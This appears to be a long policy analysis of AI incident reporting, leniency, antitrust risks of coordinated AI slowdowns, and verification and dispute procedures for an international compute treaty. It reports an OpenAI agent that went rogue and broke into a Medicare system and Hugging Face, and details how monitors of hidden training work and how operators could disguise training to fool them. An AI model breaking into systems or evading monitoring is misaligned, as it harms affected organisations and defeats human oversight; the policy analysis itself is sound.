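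The inquiry ended without a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current Australian law, that the police had not opened an investigation, and that nobody expected OpenAI to face consequences. The government instead accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations. It plans to create a new regulator and set a deadline for reporting incidents, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties.

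This plan would make silence riskier and reporting safer, as the rule for disclosure recommends, but it doesn't yet set how much protection a company would get. Reporting remains voluntary, and the government intends to introduce the legislation next year, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. They have a commercial reason to want one, because a rival that stays silent currently avoids the bad publicity.

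Hawley's inquiry is more worrying for companies that are considering giving outside researchers access. OpenAI had let researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack for six days. Hawley used their findings in a letter that called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it noticed rogue behaviour. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that the researchers had not determined when OpenAI noticed the behaviour. Hawley's conclusion was therefore harsher than their findings supported.

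He also complained in his letter that OpenAI had redacted important details, and he asked 16 questions, to be answered by 1 October. House members had asked for incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar dismissed the researchers' visit as supervised access for "hand-picked investigators".

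OpenAI drew criticism for the incident it disclosed and for the details it withheld. That criticism is not the same as punishment for reporting, and Congress has good reason to investigate a company that lost control of its agents. But the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit will see far more than two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood saw in six days. Both companies will want to know who may read the evaluators' findings and how those readers may use them.

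### What the AI statutes protect

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but the office may share them with other state agencies and the federal government. The act doesn't give companies that report immunity or a reduced penalty. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million.

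The duty is also narrower than it sounds. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare break-in probably would not have met either test.

Employees get stronger protection than their employers do. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for assessing safety risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The MIRI draft treaty similarly gives whistleblowers stronger protection than it gives states.

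New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their safety practices. The defence would not have depended on whether they reported their incidents.

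The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, and the EU's whistleblower directive protects employees who report breaches. Two other provisions resemble leniency:

- When national authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company itself reported the breach.
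- A company that tests a system in a supervised "sandbox", and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, pays no fine for breaching the Act. It must still compensate anyone it harms.

Neither is much use to the developer of a general-purpose model whose agent breaks into a website. The Commission, not a national authority, sets the fines for those models, and the agent would not have been in a sandbox.

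Similar proposals in Congress are still bills. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Confidentiality would keep the summaries from competitors, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the government from acting on them.

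### When rivals agree to slow down together

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Four companies that agree to delay their next models by six months may therefore be committing a crime, though they would not break antitrust law if each decided on the same delay independently.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without examining their effects, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a joint slowdown as a restriction on output. They think companies would be safer if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables.

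This affects compute limits directly, because Amodei's proposal includes possible agreements between companies on how much compute they use for training. Good intentions may not protect such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against members bidding against one another on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

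European law carries a similar risk. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, cites the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had held back a technology that would have reduced harm, while AI companies would say theirs might cause it. But the case shows that regulators can punish an agreement to develop technology more slowly even if nobody fixes a price.

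News of the first lawsuit broke on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay. The suit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development (ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The plaintiffs argue that paying subscribers would get worse products as a result. They will have to prove an agreement, and chief executives praising the same essay in public is weak evidence of one. They may find more useful evidence in a statement by OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks.

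### Ways to permit a joint pause

Companies have several ways to reduce this risk, but most of them leave somebody free to sue.

| Route | What companies would get | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of a specific plan | The agency may change its mind, and states and customers can still sue |
| General guidance | Examples of cooperation the agencies accept | The same, and how it applies to plans unlike the examples |
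| Registered research venture | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Whether an agreement to slow down counts as research |
| Exemption passed by Congress | A defence in court | Foreign law, and state law unless Congress overrides it |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | Whether the act covers a slowdown in AI |
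| A legal limit on each company | No need for rivals to agree on anything | Whether Congress would pass it |

The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor agreements between competitors when there is a threat to national defence. Officials must supervise the talks, and the attorney general must find that no plan less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement to produce less would be an unusual use of an act about production, though officials could argue that uncontrolled AI threatens national defence.

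The two federal antitrust agencies discouraged an exemption in September 2026. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep out competitors. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern, but said that none had asked. He was considering updating existing guidance on cybersecurity, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

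Under the 2014 cybersecurity guidance, companies can usually share technical details of threats. The guidance would be a good template for warning a rival about dangerous model behaviour. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* doubts that the guidance settles anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are much closer to what companies compete on.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all, given the 1978 engineers' case. If that expert is right, guidance could reassure companies about sharing information but would leave a joint pause open to antitrust challenge.

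A compute treaty would avoid most of this antitrust problem if Congress turned its limits into law, since each company would then be obeying a statute. The problem mainly affects companies that want to act before governments do.

### The case against immunity

Immunity from lawsuits can deprive victims of compensation. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, including some from families who say ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death. Those families never agreed to give up their claims so that a company would be more open with regulators. Suppose an AI agent destroys a hospital's records and the hospital learns the cause from the developer's report. If that report gave the developer immunity, the hospital would have to pay for the damage itself.

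Large companies could also use safety cooperation to protect their position. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear this. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. One expert on the Chamber's panel mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. These are good arguments against letting the leading laboratories write rules for everyone else. They are weaker against a pause that binds only those laboratories, because smaller companies could then catch up.

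The most common worry about immunity is that it makes companies careless. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million liability from 20 to 5 per cent. It saves an expected $75 million, so the company should buy it. If reporting an incident halved the liability, the safeguard would save only $37.5 million, less than it costs, and the company might not buy it.

But that assumes that every incident becomes known. If outsiders discover only 40 per cent of unreported incidents, the safeguard saves a company that plans to keep quiet an expected $30 million, less than it would save a company that reports everything and pays half. Neither saving covers this safeguard's cost, but a safeguard costing $35 million would be worth buying only under the lenient rule. Leniency can therefore make companies more careful when incidents are hard to discover. The Medicare break-in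 seems to have been hard to discover, because the Australian government learned of it from OpenAI about three months later.

This argument supports a discount but not full immunity, which would remove the financial reason to buy any safeguard. It also applies better to fines than to compensation, because a government can give up part of a fine, but a discount on damages reduces what the victim receives.

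### What a promise from Washington is worth

Signing the White House Accord may have added to the companies' legal risk. On 3 December the Justice Department published a memo on corporate use of AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo cites the Accord and says companies should have rigorous internal controls. The department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct. If a company doesn't keep the voluntary commitments it signed, a prosecutor may ask why.

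Even a clear federal promise would cover only part of the risk. Suppose a company that reports an incident has a 10 per cent chance of a federal penalty, a 20 per cent chance of a state penalty and a 30 per cent chance of losing a private lawsuit. If these risks are independent, the company has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one of them. A perfectly reliable federal promise would reduce that only to 44 per cent.

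State officials don't necessarily follow the lead of a president from their own party. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although a Republican White House had celebrated self-policing two weeks earlier.

Federal policy can also depend heavily on one person. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Woodward strongly opposes prosecuting corporations and often steers cases against the advice of career prosecutors. His opposition might not protect an AI company for long enough, because prosecutors generally have five years after a conspiracy ends to bring antitrust charges. If companies ended an illegal agreement in December 2026, they could face charges until December 2031, almost three years into the next president's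 term.

Informal encouragement from officials gives companies the least protection. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal approval process that the companies had not used. An AI company that joined a pause because a White House official informally encouraged it would be in much the same position.

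A signed agreement like Stolt-Nielsen's would be far more valuable to a company that mainly feared a federal indictment than to OpenAI. Ten states and dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, and it would still have to fight most of those lawsuits.

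## Who decides whether a participant has complied

Prosecutors withdrew Stolt-Nielsen's leniency because they decided that the company had continued to collude. The wording of the promise didn't change, but a judge decided that the company had stopped colluding and restored its leniency. A promise not to punish compliance would likewise protect a state in a compute agreement only if whoever judges the state's compliance gets the answer right.

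The risk of a false alarm, a finding that a compliant participant broke the agreement, raises q even if everyone intends to keep their word. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will deliberately break its promise, and a separate 15 per cent chance of punishment over a mistaken finding. Its q is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about 24 per cent. Missed violations are also harmful, because they lower p and so narrow the gap between p and q.

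### Checking where chips are

Inspectors could start counting chips with existing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes international teams that visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites this way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

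Chips could also report their location. A chip would exchange signals with several servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly how far it was from each. It would prove its identity with a secret key. MIRI's *Summary* of the research warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip and use it to fake the location. A congested network could also cause trouble for honest owners, because it lengthens the delays and makes a chip seem further away than it is.

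Searches for undeclared chips are the least reliable of these checks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep control of declared sites even if the limits fall, because in the worst case they can cut the power. But smaller hidden sites look more like ordinary buildings, so a state that had declared everything might face more accusations about ordinary warehouses.

### Checking what chips are doing

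Inspectors also need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Chips in a large training run cycle about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly, while power use during inference varies less regularly.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart by measuring the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip, and reports 97 per cent accuracy. It also tested four ways of disguising training. For three of them, a detector built without examples of the disguise still caught at least 99 per cent of the training.

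Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the current an H200 GPU drew during its declared tasks, then flagged any current that looked different. The method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

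At that rate, each chip would cause nearly 1,000 false alarms a year, and a site with 10,000 chips would cause about ten million. One alarm is far too little data to estimate a rate, and inspectors could require several signs of trouble before reacting. Even so, nobody could treat each alarm as a violation.

The method also depends on complete recordings. In Kimpson's example, an operator declares two kinds of inference and some idle time, but the inspectors record only one kind of inference. Nobody has cheated, yet in his test a monitor with that gap in its recordings was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

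The obvious remedy is to add the missing recordings, but doing this badly can make the monitor miss episodes it should detect. When Kimpson used the idle recording only to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. An operator could also cause this failure by secretly training during the recording. Inspectors would therefore have reason to be wary when an operator asks them to correct a faulty set of recordings, even if the operator is honest.

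A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. Its detector caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent. But the meter detects a rhythm in power use, so permitted work with a similar rhythm also sets it off.

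*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) detects training from the readings that chips produce about their own activity. Kimpson reports that this method was 98 per cent accurate across nine types of chip, but only 43 per cent accurate when training was disguised in one particular way. An operator could also fake the readings, because they come from its own machines.

Inspectors could instead rerun part of the declared work, as Shavit's protocol would do for training. Two runs of the same work can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and do many calculations in parallel. A cheating operator could use those differences to hide extra work, and an honest one might struggle to explain them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce inference exactly if they know certain details of how it ran.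 They would still need a data centre that every party trusted with its secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Checks on network traffic could help too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a code and a time for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic.

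| Method | Evidence by late 2026 | How an honest owner could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Routine at nuclear sites and feasible now at data centres | Someone miscounts or records a wrong serial number |
| Location signals from chips | Technically possible, but current chips are not secure enough | A slow network makes the chip seem too far away |
| Power measurement at the chip | Experiments on single chips | Inspectors never recorded one of its permitted tasks |
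| Power measurement for a whole site | Simulations | A permitted task has a rhythm like training |
| Rerunning declared work | Exact reruns of inference, but no trusted data centre | A missing detail makes the results differ |
| Network records | Proposal | Its records don't account for all the traffic |

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think governments could verify limits on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme would require special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. An agreement signed before these were ready would have to rely more on inspectors.

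### How often honest participants would raise an alarm

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms if inspectors use it often enough. Suppose an agreement covers 100 sites, all of them compliant, and inspectors check each site every quarter. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a compliant site, inspectors can expect four false alarms from 400 checks each year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

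A country with 25 of these sites has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If one false alarm in 20 led to sanctions, the country would have about a 39 per cent chance of being wrongly sanctioned within ten years. That is too high for the government in the earlier example, which would comply only if q was below a third.

These figures assume that the checks are independent. In practice, one site with an unusual but permitted workload might fail all four of its checks while the other 99 sites pass all of theirs. There would still be four false alarms that year, but they would make one honest owner look like a persistent cheat.

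An alarm is also weaker evidence of a violation than the test's accuracy suggests. Suppose that 1 per cent of checks involve a real violation, and that the test detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant cases. In 10,000 checks, the test would flag 90 of the 100 violations and 99 of the 9,900 compliant cases. So 90 of the 189 alarms, or about 48 per cent, would be correct.

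Alarms would be even less reliable if violations were rarer. If only one check in 1,000 involved a real violation, about 8 per cent of alarms would be correct. When nearly everyone complies, most accusations based on a single test will be false.

### What a second test adds

Inspectors could require a second test to confirm the first before accusing anyone. The table shows what happens when the second test is as accurate as the first but repeats some of its mistakes.

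| Out of 10,000 checks | Violations flagged | Compliant cases flagged | Chance that the accusation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Two independent tests | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Second test repeats 20% of false alarms | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| Second test repeats 50% of false alarms | 81 | 50 | 62% |

The second test also misses more violators, 19 instead of 10. That lowers p a little, but the far smaller risk of a false accusation probably matters more to an honest participant.

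Most of this benefit disappears if both tests share a weakness. Two monitors that relied on the same incomplete recordings would fail together, for example. Power meters can share a weakness too. A data centre might run a permitted scientific simulation that alternates between calculation and communication, as training does. Two power meters would then both raise a false alarm, however precise they were. Rerunning the declared work would be a better second test, because its result would not depend on the pattern of power use.

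Negotiators can also agree in advance on how to resolve confusion they can foresee. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, so the Soviet Union could keep the permitted missile without facing constant accusations about it.

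### Who finds a violation under the MIRI draft

In the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body gathers evidence, but an Executive Council decides whether a party has broken the rules. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and both must agree to any action it takes. Either country can also veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries may join the Council later, or take part in its debates if the members invite them.

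A dispute begins when one party raises a concern about another. The accused party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Council can ask the technical body for documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.

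If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

The draft sets no standard of proof for this finding, gives the accused party no clear right to see the evidence against it, and provides no appeal. The definitions also include a harsh presumption that a party exceeding the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. A mistake about the size of a training run could therefore lead to an accusation of endangering humanity.

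The draft does protect an accused party in some ways. That party must approve the inspectors who visit, and the Council can send no more than 20 challenge inspections a year to its territory. It can also complain if another party misuses Protective Actions.

The strongest protection is the requirement for consensus, but only the Council's members, the United States and China, can use it to block findings against themselves. A third country has no vote, and both members might gain if it lost its chips, since they lead the industry it is trying to enter. If they share that interest, requiring them to agree protects an honest third country less than it might expect.

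Even a veto doesn't prevent punishment, because the draft lets any party take Protective Actions on its own, without waiting for the Council. The party must have "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the party should normally try milder steps first, including sanctions. It must also publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action meets these conditions.

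Suppose American intelligence wrongly concludes that a Chinese data centre is running a banned training run. China can block a formal finding, but the United States can still impose sanctions or disable the site. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States can block any criticism of itself. Scher and colleagues spell out these powers because they think the threat of force is essential to deterrence, and they hope that clear limits will discourage misuse. Those limits would help, but the United States would still be judging its own accusation in this case.

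An honest owner could also lose the use of its chips without any finding against it. If the technical body decides it can't verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. This is a sensible precaution, but verification methods are still so immature that it could affect many compliant sites.

### How existing treaty bodies decide

The IAEA separates its inspectors from the governments that make the final decision. The inspectors' findings go through the director general to a board of 35 states, which can declare a state non-compliant by majority vote. Under the standard inspection agreement, the board may act if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, a test that an honest state with poor records could fail. Before acting, the board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state cannot take the board's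 finding to arbitration, although it can take many other disputes there.

A board of governments can also reach different decisions in similar cases. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding. In September 2005 the board found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Iran had hidden far more work for much longer, which may well justify the difference. But South Korea was an American ally, so Iran had grounds to suspect favouritism.

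The board found Iran non-compliant again on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Israel had prepared the attack well before the vote, so the finding didn't cause it. But the timing made it easier for Iranian officials to portray the inspectors as helping Iran's enemies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it easier to get an inspection than the MIRI draft does. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-state council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This can also help an honest state that wants to clear its name, because its rivals can't easily block the inspection. If the council later decides the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

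The procedure is untested, however. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), citing a source from 2021, reports that no state had ever used it.

| | MIRI draft | IAEA | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | 35 states, by majority | 41 states, by two-thirds on matters of substance |
| Standard | None stated | The agency can't verify that no material was diverted | The treaty sets no standard of proof |
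| Time to answer | 5 days | Every reasonable opportunity | 10 days for a request to clarify |
| Possible result | Loss of hardware, sanctions or force | Loss of assistance and a report to the UN Security Council | Loss of treaty rights, joint measures or referral to the UN |

In Syria, the convention's investigators adopted their own standard, "reasonable grounds", for identifying who had used chemical weapons. In April 2020 they blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017, and a year later the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

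A majority of 35 states is harder for one rival to control than a council of two, though it is not necessarily impartial, since governments vote with their allies. The MIRI draft could add a standard of proof and a separate panel of technical experts without giving up the American and Chinese vetoes. Both countries would probably insist on keeping their vetoes, as neither is likely to let other countries decide whether it may use its own chips.

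### Whether careful procedure is too slow

An accused government would have five days to reply, but ten thousand H100s could in principle finish a banned training run in a little over a day. Scher and colleagues chose five days instead of the ten in the Chemical Weapons Convention because AI advances so quickly, and they think even five may be too many. They hope parties will wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it believes its security is at stake.

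The delays over Iran had more to do with politics than with deadlines for reply. The IAEA's board waited three years after the exposure of Natanz to find Iran in non-compliance, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with it. A shorter deadline would not have made those governments more willing to accuse Iran.

Inspectors also need less evidence to pause a training run than to punish its owner. If they wrongly switched off 10,000 chips for five days, the lost computing time would be worth about $2.4 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Four such mistakes a year would cost under $10 million across the whole agreement. The losses could be much higher if hospitals or banks relied on the site, and a rival might raise false concerns to keep interrupting it. But a mistaken pause would still do much less damage than sanctions that cut off a country's chip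 supply.

A pause has to come quickly, because a finished model is easy to copy and hide. Sanctions can wait, since they would hurt a violator about as much after a month's investigation as after two days. A hasty punishment could also speed up the race the agreement was meant to prevent, because a wrongly punished state would have good reason to leave and resume training.

The hardest case is a suspected site whose government refuses to pause work or admit inspectors. Other states would have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting while a dangerous training run might be finishing. Refusal makes a violation more likely but doesn't prove it, because a compliant government might keep inspectors out to protect military secrets in the same building.

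## Designing a promise that participants can rely on

Suppose a state owns 40,000 AI chips that it bought openly and 6,000 that a trading company smuggled in for it. A compute agreement requires it to declare all of them. If it stays silent about the smuggled chips, it has a 30 per cent chance of a punishment that would do it 100 units of harm. Declaring them would do it 10 units of harm by limiting how it can use them and 5 by exposing secrets, even if everyone keeps their word. Under the rule for disclosure, it should declare the smuggled chips only if it thinks the chance of being punished afterwards is below 15 per cent.

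Three actors could punish a state for what it declares: the exporting state's president, the exporting state's legislature, and an ally that sells chipmaking equipment. Suppose that, without special protection, the risks are 10, 20 and 15 per cent, as in the earlier example. The combined risk is about 39 per cent, so the state at risk declares nothing.

Pauly stresses that assurances can work without being perfectly credible. Negotiators can leave some risk in place, but they have to either bring the 39 per cent figure below the limit or raise the limit.

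### A separate penalty for each obligation

The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council respond to any violation with any penalty in the draft, from extra monitoring to recommending force. In theory, filing a register late could bring the same response as a banned training run. An annex could instead reserve one penalty for each obligation, as in this example.

| Obligation | Penalty for breaking it | What ends the penalty |
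|---|---|---|
| Submit a complete register | No new chip licences | Inspectors confirm the missing entries |
| Keep large clusters in monitored sites | Inspectors switch off the cluster | The owner moves it to a monitored site |
| Stay below the training limit | Loss of hardware and wider trade sanctions | The developer surrenders the model and the chips that trained it |

If the exporter withheld chip licences only for breaches of the compute agreement, the state would know that a dispute over hacking should not affect its licences. However, the exporter would lose leverage in other disputes. The penalty may also be too small to deter a breach, since an owner who values a hidden cluster more than new licences will accept the loss.

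Suppose this cuts the president's chance of punishing from 10 to 5 per cent. The overall risk falls only to 35 per cent, because the legislature and the ally have promised nothing.

### A limited window for declaring existing chips

An amnesty for smuggled chips should cover only those that arrived before a fixed date. Negotiators should choose a date before the talks became public, or traders will rush to bring in more chips while the amnesty is on offer. The state then has a limited time to declare its chips, and nobody may penalise it for having them or for how it got them.

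This protection should apply only if the declaration is complete. Otherwise the state might follow Iraq's example and declare only the chips that investigators already know about.

The length of the window is difficult to set. Scher and colleagues give parties 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but their own timetable for finding clusters is slower:

- above 10,000 H100-equivalents, on the first day;
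- above 1,000, by day 10;
- above 100, by day 100;
- the rest, within two years.

An honest government could therefore file its register on time and still miss some small private clusters. The window should protect a government that promptly reports each cluster it discovers later. To prevent abuse, this extension could exclude clusters that the government owns or controls.

Compensation would also encourage owners to come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the owners' chips or let owners keep them in monitored facilities with subsidised electricity. If this compensation were worth 4 to the state, its loss from giving up free use of its chips would fall from 10 to 6, and the limit would rise from 15 to 19 per cent. Paying full price for smuggled chips would be hard to defend, so subsidised electricity is probably easier to offer.

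### Domestic laws and promises from allies

The legislature is the biggest risk in the example. Agreements often need a domestic law to put them into effect, as when Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. A similar act for a compute agreement could forbid penalties based on declared chips.

The act would also have to protect the brokers and officials whom a register might expose. If its protection covered only the register, prosecutors could use a serial number to find a shipping invoice and then charge the broker using the invoice as evidence. American law already offers stronger protection to witnesses whom the government compels to testify. In 1972 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which prosecutors who later charge such a witness must prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

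That protection would make some smugglers harder to convict, even when investigators had built a case on their own. Prosecutors could reduce the problem by sealing copies of their existing files before they receive the register.

The ally has to make the same promise in its own name. The MIRI draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, so the United States could block a sale that the Dutch government wanted to allow. Council members would therefore also have to promise not to use what a register revealed as grounds for vetoing equipment sales.

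Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and admit inspectors under a separate arrangement. That declaration could include a promise not to punish. But each additional government may want something in return and may ask to read the register.

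The table shows how these protections might add up, assuming that each lowers one actor's chance of punishing to 5 per cent.

| Protection added | President | Legislature | Ally | Chance that at least one punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 15% | 39% |
| Separate penalties | 5% | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| Domestic law | 5% | 5% | 15% | 23% |
| Ally's promise | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% |

The state should now declare its chips, but only just. It expects to lose about 29 by declaring them and 30 by staying silent.

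### Ending and restoring penalties

If the exporter already has sanctions in place, the state also needs to know how they will end. Under the MIRI draft, Protective Actions must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up its chips, or when the acting party decides that the threat has passed. The draft has no similar list for sanctions. Since either council member can veto the technical body's decisions, a member might be able to block the certification that would end its own Protective Action.

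Making relief the default would be safer. Sanctions could end 30 days after inspectors confirm the register, unless both council members agree to keep them. A single member could then no longer prolong them by doing nothing. The risk for the exporter is that inspectors approve a false register and the sanctions lapse before anyone notices.

The exporter will accept that risk more readily if the sanctions can return after a proven breach. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had such a provision, but it required little proof. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and the United States could each veto that vote, so any one of them could in effect restore the sanctions alone.

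A compute agreement could instead require a panel of technical experts to confirm a breach, using two tests that don't share a weakness, before a penalty returns. Only the penalty reserved for the breached obligation would return. This process would be slower, so inspectors would need the power to pause suspicious work in the meantime. Companies may also be reluctant to sign long contracts if sanctions could return, as European banks were in Iran. The agreement could exempt contracts signed in good faith before the breach.

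Even a careful panel will sometimes be wrong. If there is a 3 per cent chance that the panel wrongly finds the state in breach and penalties follow, the total risk rises from 14 to about 17 per cent, which is above the limit, so the state keeps its chips hidden.

Better detection would change this. If a state that stayed silent faced a 40 per cent chance of punishment, the limit would rise to 25 per cent. More searching might also produce more false findings, but even if their chance doubled to 6 per cent, the total risk would be about 19 per cent and the state would still do better by declaring. Better detection helps by making silence more dangerous, so it works only in combination with the protections above.

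### Small reciprocal steps

The state could also declare its chips in five batches of 1,200, and the exporter could grant some licences after each one. Pauly says such step-by-step bargains guard against deception and can build trust. He adds that rewards should not shift the balance of power, so advanced chips are a riskier reward than money or ordinary trade.

The exporter has less reason to keep its promise as fewer batches remain. Suppose there are five batches, each worth 5 to the exporter, and it could gain 12 by imposing sanctions. After the first batch it has 20 still to come, so it keeps its promise. After the third it has only 10 to come, so it imposes the sanctions. If the state foresees this, it won't hand over the third batch. But then the exporter has no reason to keep its promise after the second, so the state won't hand over that one either, and by the same reasoning it won't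 hand over the first.

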